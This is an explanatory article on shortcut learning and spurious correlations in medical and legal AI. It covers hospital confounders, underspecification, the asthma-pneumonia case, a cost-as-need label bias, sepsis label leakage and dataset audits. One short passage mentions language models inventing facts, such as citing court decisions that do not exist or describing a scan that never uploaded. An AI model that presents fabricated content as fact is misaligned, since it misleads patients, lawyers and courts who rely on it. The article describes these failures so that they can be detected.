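# Spurious correlations and false information in deep learning for medicine and law

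## How a model can be right for the wrong reason

Deep learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a system that recognises pneumonia on chest X-rays, engineers collect thousands of X-rays already labelled with whether the patient had pneumonia, and a program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. Hospitals use such systems to read scans and estimate patients' risks. Lawyers use them to find precedents and draft documents, and some courts and police forces use predictive tools that raise many of the same problems. Because training only adjusts a system to match its examples, the system can give correct answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient or the case, and still score well in tests.

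### What training asks for

The program is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with anywhere from thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For an X-ray, the brightness of each pixel goes in and a score between 0 and 1 comes out, which a doctor might read as the probability of pneumonia. The recorded answer for each image is its label. Training usually starts from random parameters. The network scores some images, a formula called the loss function turns the gap between each score and its label into a penalty, and an optimiser nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the penalty. This repeats many times. With N images x₁ … x_N, labels y₁ … y_N and a network f with parameters θ, training looks for the θ that minimises the average penalty:

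(1/N) × Σ Loss( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

The training objective includes images and their labels, but not the reason an image deserves its label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this gap with a network that learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds using labelled pictures, without any account of what makes a bird a waterbird. Most of the waterbirds have water behind them, so the network can lower its average penalty by using the background, just as it can by using the feet.

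The link between water and the label "waterbird" is a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical link between a cue and the answer that holds in the collected data but not for the reason the task is about, so it may not hold elsewhere. Such a link can be strong and can reflect a real pattern in the world. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, and Steinmann and colleagues call correlations of this sort world-induced. They call others sampling-induced, as when one photographer happens to have taken and signed all the waterbird pictures. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the distraction. A spurious correlation in the data becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on the cue.

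Often a third factor links the cue to the label. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) describes a confounder as a variable that influences both the input and the label. In medical imaging, the hospital is the obvious candidate, because it determines which machine takes the image, which changes the pixels, and which patients are scanned, which changes how often the label is "pneumonia".

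### A worked example with two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 chest X-rays. Hospital A treats many severe cases, and 40% of its images show pneumonia, compared with 5% of hospital B's.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Both | 450 | 1,550 | 2,000 |

If a model ignores the lungs and uses only a mark that identifies the hospital, its best possible output is 0.40 for every image from A and 0.05 for every image from B.

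Medical papers often report a model's quality as its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This example has 450 × 1,550 = 697,500 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The model ranks a pair correctly when the sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, which happens in 400 × 950 = 380,000 pairs. In another 287,500 pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and their scores tie, which adds half that number, 143,750. The AUC is therefore (380,000 + 143,750) / 697,500, or about 0.75.

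The same figure follows from two rates that doctors use more often. If the model flags everyone from A, its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, is 400/450, or 89%. Its false-positive rate, the share of healthy patients it flags, is 600/1,550, or 39%. For a model with only two possible scores, the AUC equals (1 + sensitivity − false-positive rate) / 2, which gives 0.75.

Within either hospital, however, the AUC is exactly 0.5. Every patient at A gets a score of 0.40, so every pair ties, and patients at B also all share one score. A doctor at A therefore can't use the score to tell which of this morning's patients has pneumonia.

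Training nevertheless rewards this model. The usual loss for such tasks, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model that outputs the overall rate of 22.5% for everyone has an average loss of about 0.53. Using the hospital mark lowers the loss to about 0.44 without any medical knowledge.

The hospital is useful information for some purposes. A doctor at A is right to start with a higher suspicion of illness than a doctor at B, and a tool for planning beds across both sites might legitimately use the difference. The cue is spurious here because the task is to tell from the lungs who is ill.

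The problem becomes visible under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If a third hospital buys the model and its X-rays carry none of the marks the model learned to use, every patient may receive the same score, which gives an AUC of 0.5. If the two original hospitals swap their mix of patients, so that 5% of patients at A and 40% at B have pneumonia, the AUC falls to about 0.25, which is worse than chance. The example is simplified, since a real network would probably use some information from both the lungs and the hospital marks. But *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recounts that networks have used real hospital marks, such as a metal token visible on the X-ray.

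### Why the usual test hides the fault

Developers test their models on images kept out of training, usually chosen at random from the whole collection. This catches a network that has only memorised its training images. It doesn't catch one that recognises the hospital instead of the disease, because a random split puts the same mixture of hospitals A and B, with the same rates of 40% and 5%, in both sets. That network scores about 0.75 in both training and testing, which can falsely reassure developers.

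Geirhos and colleagues showed this effect by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position. Testing it on more images with the old layout could not have revealed which of the three rules it had learned.

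A model can score far higher in validation than on new patients, as a recent experiment with breast MRI scans shows. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) used scans from a single university hospital to train networks to sort individual slices into those with a tumour and those without. They chose the training images so that every slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. The researchers report that people cannot tell the two scanners' images apart by eye. The validation images, which developers use to pick the best version of a model, followed the same pattern. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified 99% of the validation slices correctly, but only 52% of slices from 150 other patients selected without that pattern. Ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results. A ResNet-50 trained on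 the same number of patients without the pattern scored 75% in validation and 77% in the final test, so anyone choosing between the two networks by validation score would have picked the one that did worse on new patients.

The researchers deliberately built in a perfect correlation, which is rare in hospital records. The experiment shows what a network can do with such a cue, but not how often this happens in products on the market.

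### Equal scores, different rules

A shortcut can sometimes raise a model's test score. In the two-hospital example, a model that uses both the lungs and the hospital mark will outscore one that uses only the lungs on any test drawn from the same two hospitals. Choosing the model with the higher score then means choosing the one that relies on the hospital mark. In the stars and moons example, however, position and shape both give perfect answers, so the score can't show which one the network uses.

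D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the silent case underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2020). A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Developers tend to treat such models as interchangeable, yet they can behave differently in use. Two networks trained on the stars and moons, one using shape and the other position, would score the same on the ordinary test but give different answers once the shapes moved. D'Amour and colleagues describe underspecification as common in systems based on deep learning and as a key reason why models often do unexpectedly badly in the real world. They also outline stress tests, which examine how a model behaves beyond its overall score.

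*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compares two image classifiers that both reach strong accuracy on a task involving glasses and finds that they rely on different features, including quite different spurious ones. It also finds that a poor model's mistakes often come from having learned too little, so looking for shortcuts explains less there than it does in models that score well. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines a risk model for prostate cancer by plotting how its predictions change as one input varies. It looks for curves that change direction where they should only rise or only fall, a problem that an overall score may not reveal.

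Retraining a model, even on the same data, may produce one that gets the same score by following a different rule, so a careful check of last year's version provides little evidence about this year's.

### Why networks settle on the easier cue

When several rules fit the data, a network tends to learn whichever is easiest for it to learn. Geirhos and colleagues compared this tendency to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". Which rule is easiest depends on the combination of the network's design, the data, the loss function and the optimiser. Once a network has learned a simple predictor that works, cross-entropy loss provides little pressure to learn anything else. The standard optimisers also favour simple functions. The star-and-moon network could use position because each of its units received the whole image, and the researchers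 note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have taken that shortcut. Adding data rarely helps if the new data contain the same correlation.

According to Steinmann and colleagues, networks also tend to rely on the shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious one. That condition seems easy to meet in medicine, where early signs of disease can be faint and variable while a scanner leaves the same trace on every image. Very large networks can also memorise the few training cases that contradict the shortcut and keep using it for the rest.

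The MRI experiment offers some support for the idea that ease matters. Won and colleagues also tested other cues, each matched to the label as strictly as field strength had been. Turning the images upside down for one label did as much damage as field strength, with accuracy falling from 100% in validation to 52% in the test. When the cue was the patient's ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery, ResNet-50 still classified between 71% and 74% of the test slices correctly, presumably because a single slice shows only faint signs of these things. So a model does not always learn a shortcut when the data contain a perfect spurious correlation, and a list of suspicious correlations is only the start of an investigation. The idea that networks learn whatever is easiest is not settled, though. Steinmann and colleagues cite cases in which networks learned the spurious cue even though it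 was no easier than the relevant one.

### Irrelevant cues and missing evidence

In every example so far, the cue was real. The X-ray came from hospital A, and the scanner had a 1.5-tesla magnet. The model was wrong to rely on a fact that has no bearing on whether this patient is ill.

A model can also rely on information that is false, or that it never received. Geirhos and colleagues mentioned networks that produced plausible image captions without using the images, and Pathak and colleagues list confident false answers among the known failures of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. False content that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. For example, a model drafting a legal brief may cite a decision that no court issued, or a medical model may describe an X-ray that failed to upload.

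Both faults arise because a caption that suits most pictures will often suit the one at hand, and training rewards the model for using it. They need different checks, and a system can pass one and fail the other. To expose reliance on an irrelevant cue, a tester changes or removes the cue, leaves the medical content alone, and sees whether the answer changes. To expose reliance on missing evidence, the tester either withholds the evidence and sees whether the model answers just as confidently, or searches the court's records for the cited decision.

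How thoroughly a model should be checked depends on the harm its errors can do. A use is high-stakes when an error, such as a missed tumour or a wrongful detention, can deprive a particular person of their health, liberty or livelihood, and that person cannot easily undo the harm. The problem is worse if the person never learns that a model was involved or cannot contest its output, and worse again if one model serves many hospitals or courts and repeats the same mistake in each. Training minimises average error, which does not reflect any of these differences. A mistake about a patient at a small rural clinic counts as one part in N, whatever the consequences for the patient. This is one argument for legal duties to check such systems before anyone uses them.

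## Choosing what the model predicts and which information it may use

Developers fix much of what a model will learn before training starts, when they choose its label and its inputs. A mistake at this stage is hard to find later, because they usually test the model against the same label. Before training anything, a team should write down:

- what the label measures, and how that differs from what users want to know;
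- what each input records, including what a blank or a zero means;
- when each input becomes available, compared with the moment of the decision;
- which links between inputs and label would survive a change of practice, such as a new admissions policy.

Column names are rarely enough to settle what a model should predict or which information it may use. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues studied the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found a heart rate of 0 for 91% of them. The zero meant that staff had not measured the heart rate or had assumed it was normal. The records also use 0 for a missing test of blood urea, which can indicate kidney damage when it is high. A model trained on the records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a zero for blood urea, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well,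 so the column also reflects a doctor's first impression of the patient.

### How treatment can reverse a correlation

A causal diagram helps with the last item on the list. It is a sketch in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. This one shows how asthma might affect a pneumonia patient's chance of dying:

```
            raises the risk
asthma ----------------------------> death
   |                                   ^
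   |                                   |
   +---------> intensive care ---------+
   makes likelier         lowers the risk
```

Suppose that pneumonia kills 20% of patients with asthma and 12% of patients without it when they are treated outside intensive care, and that intensive care cuts any patient's risk to a quarter of that. (These numbers are invented.) Doctors know that asthma raises the risk, so they send 90% of the asthmatic patients to intensive care and only 10% of the others. The death rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5% among asthmatic patients and 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.1% among the others. Asthma looks protective in the hospital's records, although it raises the risk of death both in and outside intensive care.

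A model that predicts deaths from these records correctly scores asthmatic patients as low-risk, as long as doctors keep treating them as before. If the hospital uses the score to decide who can go home, asthmatic patients who are sent home lose the care that kept their death rate low, and their risk of death is 20%. The arrow from asthma to intensive care represents doctors' usual practice, which a triage tool is meant to change.

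### Asthma and pneumonia

This problem arose with real patients in the mid-1990s, when a research project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues recount that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that gives each input a single weight and adds up the results.

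Another method in the comparison was less accurate but produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the project's doctors, when the researchers asked them about the rule, thought the pattern was probably real because most such patients probably went straight into hospital and possibly into intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the doctors' judgement. The 46 inputs that Caruana and colleagues list for one of the datasets do not include the treatment each patient received, so those data can't confirm it.

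The team chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive. They could have repaired the networks too, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended sending them home. Nobody showed that the networks had learned the asthma rule, but the team reasonably inferred it because a weaker method had found the rule in the same data.

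Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets two decades later with a generalised additive model. If p is the predicted probability of death, the model has the form

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. The curves can take almost any shape, which makes the model more flexible than logistic regression. The model only adds the terms together, so a doctor can see what each term contributes to the prediction by looking at its graph. One extra point on a graph's vertical axis more than doubles the predicted odds of death. The model used 10 pairs of inputs and reached an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.84 for logistic regression on the same patients.

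The asthma graph immediately showed that asthma again appeared to lower the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower it, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was again the reason. They proposed investigating those two terms and correcting the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk.

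Both repairs have limits. Setting the term to zero means that a history of asthma adds nothing to a patient's score, although the doctors considered it a serious risk factor. Redrawing the term requires a number that the records do not contain. In the invented example, the correct death rates for patients outside intensive care are 20% with asthma and 12% without, but the overall rates by asthma status are 6.5% and 11.1%. Deleting the asthma column and retraining may not help either, because related inputs such as wheezing could carry part of the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs are not causal and that some would change if the inputs changed. The doctors could spot the problem because the model was readable, which is one argument in the wider dispute over interpretable models, but they needed medical knowledge to correct it.

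### Cost as a label for need

The label in the pneumonia data was at least an outcome that doctors cared about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system whose label was a substitute for such an outcome. US health systems used it to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The system predicted a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

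The researchers compared the scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. But the system predicted costs, the label it was trained on, about equally well for both groups, so a test against that label alone would have found little wrong. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients had later costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

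The gap came from the difference between needing care and receiving it. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to lower trust in the health system and worse treatment within it. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. Leaving race out of the inputs could not prevent this, because the difference was in the cost label. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

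To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
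| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both high-cost patients and ill patients, but the share of Black patients in the group most likely to get help was almost twice as high with one model as with another.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index combining health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%. Even a count of illnesses is only a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from extra care. Health systems assume that the sickest patients would benefit most, but using these labels does not test that assumption. A similar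 gap arises when a police tool uses arrests as its label for crime.

### The Epic sepsis score

The timing of inputs matters most for models that run continuously. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a model from Epic Systems, a US supplier of health-record software, that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis throughout a hospital stay and can alert staff when the score is high. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics improve survival.

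*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of the model's training data. The AUC was 0.63. The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. It caught 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

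Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about the label. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

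Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then examined how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that someone already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers scored the model three times, with an earlier cutoff for its predictions each time.

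| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, meaning that the model's inputs include traces of what clinicians have already concluded, such as an order for antibiotics. Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because the model also had less information earlier in a stay. Whatever the cause, 0.47 is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants a warning before its staff suspect sepsis.

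Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Counting only predictions made before clinicians had acted lowered the new model's range slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, however, only 13% to 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. The study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations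 were still using the first version in August 2025.

The timing check is still necessary despite the improvement. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medication and procedures among the second version's inputs. That version's label also depends on what doctors do. Under Sepsis-3, the definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues applied, a patient counts as a case only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated is recorded as not having had it. The label can come late, too. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that warned three hours before that onset would look early in a test but would be four hours later than the average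 recommendation.

### Why the lesson carries over to deep networks

None of the systems hospitals used in these cases is known to have been a deep network. The pneumonia team decided not to use its neural networks, which were 1990s designs. Obermeyer and colleagues do not say what type of model the care-management system used. Epic's first version was a logistic regression, and its second combines many small decision trees.

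The faults came from the records, and a model can lower its average error against the label by learning them. Logistic regression, if-then rules and the additive model all learned the asthma pattern. A deep network trained on the same table could lower its error in the same way, and the pattern would be harder for its developers to see. It would also be harder to remove from other kinds of data. An engineer can delete a column called "asthma", but a network trained on doctors' notes may pick up the same information from a mention of an inhaler.

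### When to keep a cue that is not a cause

A model need not use only the causes of an outcome, since doctors also rely on signs that are not causes. A high fever is often a result of serious infection, and the additive model was right to raise the predicted risk for patients who had one. Whether a model is suitable also depends on the task. Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model good for health insurers but insists that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get, and the low death rate among asthmatic patients is correct for that purpose.

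A team can keep a non-causal cue if it can answer yes to all of these:

1. Will the cue be known before the decision, and before the staff whom the model is meant to help have reached their own conclusion?
2. Would its link to what users want to know remain if people acted on the model's output?
3. Is there evidence, or at least a good reason to expect, that the link holds where and when the model will run?

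| Cue | Use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High fever | Pneumonia triage | Keep: the link comes from the illness |
| Asthma | Insurer's forecast of deaths | Keep while care stays the same |
| Asthma | Pneumonia triage | Repair: the low death rate depends on the care that triage decides |
| Urea test not ordered | Pneumonia triage | Exclude, or keep only if doctors will go on ordering tests as before |
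| Antibiotics ordered | Early warning of sepsis | Exclude: a doctor already suspects infection |
| Past medical costs | Choosing patients for extra care | Possible as an input if the label measures illness; check the result by group |

Answering the third question takes data as well as reasoning, because links can fail in ways that no diagram shows. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, when nurses said there were too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* names the changed mix of patients as a possible cause.

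Excluding a cue can make a model less accurate, which also leads it to misjudge patients. The pneumonia team accepted an AUC 0.09 lower on one dataset in exchange for a model it could interpret. When developers are unsure whether to exclude a cue, they can train the model with and without it and compare the two versions on predictions made before anyone acted on the case. If the cue improves only later predictions, they can remove it without losing accuracy that users need.

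## Searching the training data for misleading cues

Misleading cues are harder to find in an X-ray than in a table of patient records, which a developer can check column by column. The hospital, the scanner and the staff all leave traces in the image, often too faint to see. But most medical images come with recorded attributes, such as the date, the machine and the patient's age. A dataset audit uses these attributes to look for possible shortcuts before anyone trains a model.

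### Why patient traits are not enough

Teams that check for bias often start with age, sex and race. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) warns that audits limited to legally protected traits may miss subtler flaws. Older X-ray studies suggest how much such audits could miss.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a real equivalent of the two-hospital example. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% in a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. Networks could identify which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients only by the pneumonia rate of their hospital gave an AUC of 0.86. A network trained on both collections to find pneumonia reached an AUC of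 0.93 on new images from the same two sources, but only about 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

Misleading cues also arise within one hospital system. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) found that networks could identify the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUC of 1.00, and whether the doctor had marked the scan as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. A network trained to find fractures had an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set. The AUC fell to 0.67 on test patients chosen so that traits such as age and sex no longer predicted fractures. It fell to 0.52, close to chance, when the researchers also balanced the test set by scanner, scheduling data and other data about hospital procedures, so an audit of patient traits alone would have found only part of the problem.

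In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Knees don't show whether someone avoids either, and the researchers traced the result to confounders that the networks could pick up from the images. The same problem would be much harder to suspect in a model that predicted something medically plausible.

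Recording the scanner model may not be enough, because individual devices of the same model can differ. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and builds a picture from the sound that comes back. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, examined four devices of the same model and found that each had its own pattern of sensor noise, laser energy or broken sensors. After they applied five corrections to the patients' images, including averaging out noise and filling in for the broken sensors, a network could still recognise the device with an AUC of 1.0. With all the laser's wavelengths available, a network could do so with an AUC of 0.98 from a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the picture.

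Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease and varied how strongly the device correlated with the disease in the training data. With no correlation, the networks did about equally well on patients examined with either device, although the device was just as recognisable. As the correlation grew, they increasingly classified patients examined with one device as ill and patients examined with the other as healthy. At a perfect correlation, the predictions depended on the device alone. A recognisable cue became a shortcut only when it also correlated with the label, so an audit has to measure both how recognisable a cue is and how strongly it correlates with the label.

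### Utility

G-AUDIT, a method from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), does this for images, text and tables. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, call the first measure utility, meaning how much an attribute A tells about the label Y. They calculate it as mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

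H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the entropy of the label, which measures its uncertainty in bits. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known.

In the two-hospital example, 22.5% of all images show pneumonia, 40% at hospital A and 5% at hospital B. The hospitals supply equal numbers of images, so:

- H(Y) = −0.225 log₂ 0.225 − 0.775 log₂ 0.775 ≈ 0.769 bits
- H(Y|A) ≈ ½ × 0.971 + ½ × 0.286 ≈ 0.629 bits
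- MI(A; Y) ≈ 0.14 bits

Utility is the most that a model could lower its cross-entropy loss by using only the attribute. In that example, a model that used only the hospital mark lowered its average loss from about 0.53 to 0.44. This drop is the same 0.14 bits, expressed in natural-logarithm units.

The raw figure is awkward for comparing attributes, because its ceiling depends on how uncertain the attribute and the label are to begin with. Attributes with many categories also score above zero by luck. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, showed that random groupings appear to share more information as the number of groups rises, and proposed a correction, which G-AUDIT follows:

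adjusted MI = (MI − expected MI) / (maximum MI − expected MI)

The expected value is what random pairing with the same totals would give, here about 0.0004 bits. A common choice for the maximum is √(H(A) × H(Y)), which is √(1 × 0.769), or 0.877. The adjusted utility of the hospital is then about 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the attribute determines the label. Using the larger of the two entropies as the maximum would give 0.14, so a team should use the same formula for the maximum throughout an audit.

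### Detectability

The second measure is detectability, or how well a network can recover the attribute from the input X. The auditor:

1. splits the dataset into several parts and sets one aside;
2. trains a network on the other parts to predict the attribute;
3. collects its predictions, Â, for the part set aside;
4. repeats this until every sample has a prediction from a network that never trained on it;
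5. calculates MI(A; Â), with the same corrections as for utility.

In the two-hospital example, however, 400 of the 450 patients with pneumonia come from hospital A. A network could guess the hospital fairly often by looking for pneumonia, even if the hospitals left no mark on their images.

Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an artefact that did not exist. They left a set of skin images unchanged and assigned each one a made-up attribute that correlated with cancer. Networks then predicted the made-up attribute well above chance, because they could partly recognise the cancer. The researchers' remedy was to measure only the information that remains once the label is known:

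CMI(Â; A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A, Y)

This was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the non-existent artefact. The correction also did not hide real traces. When the researchers added noise too faint for people to see, the method still detected it. It failed only when the noise was so weak that networks could barely tell the altered images from the originals.

G-AUDIT controls for the label differently, by training separate predictors for each label value, such as one for malignant images and one for benign. It does this only when the label affects the input, as a disease affects a scan. For predicting deaths in intensive care, where the patient's condition affects the label, the control would create false links. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of two independent causes of death, injury and disease. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had the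 disease, so looking only at the dead makes the two seem related. It is often clear from medical knowledge whether the label affects the input or the reverse. It was unclear for one set of medical notes, so the researchers calculated detectability with and without the control and found fairly small differences.

### Ranking the attributes of a skin-cancer dataset

G-AUDIT then ranks attributes by the two measures together. Drenkow and colleagues applied it to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, with "malignant" or "benign" as the label.

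| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe how the picture was taken or stored. Networks could still recover an image's original height and width after the researchers had cropped and resized every image to the same dimensions. Size and year are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic, which would leave other traces in the picture.

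The features a doctor uses would also rank highly, so deciding whether a high-ranking attribute is spurious takes medical knowledge. Age, for example, is a known risk factor for skin cancer, so Pavlak and colleagues left it out of their list of concerns. They audited HAM10000, an older collection from two sites, and ranked the source of the image first, ahead of skin colour, rulers in the picture and ink markings on the skin. ISIC 2019 includes images from HAM10000, so the two audits are not independent, but both point to the same kind of cue.

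The utility score of zero for skin colour means that skin colour carried no measurable information about malignancy in these images, so a model would gain nothing by using it as a cue. The score does not measure whether a model would do worse on dark skin, which could still happen if, for instance, it had few examples to learn from.

Drenkow and colleagues found a related problem in 5,201 passages from medical notes used for recognising language that stigmatises patients. In two of three versions of the task, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that used specialty as a shortcut could treat these groups differently without relying on race or sex directly.

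### Estimating the worst-case loss

A utility of 0.05 has no obvious meaning for a doctor, so Drenkow and colleagues translate utility into a drop in AUC. They use an artificial cue that a network can certainly detect, such as a watermark in a fixed position. At first, the watermark matches the label perfectly. The researchers then reverse it for a random share of the images, which lowers its utility, and train a model on the result. They test the model twice, once with the watermark matching the label as often as in training and once with the watermark always opposite to the label. The difference in AUC between the two tests estimates the largest drop that a cue with that utility could cause. Repeating the procedure with other shares gives a curve, from which the auditor can read the estimated largest drop for each real attribute based on its utility.

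The estimated loss was about 0.2 for year and image size. Even cues this weak can matter. If half the images were malignant, a watermark that matched the label in 63% of images would have a utility of about 0.05. It would help only a little with any one patient, but the network would still lower its average loss over thousands of images by using it.

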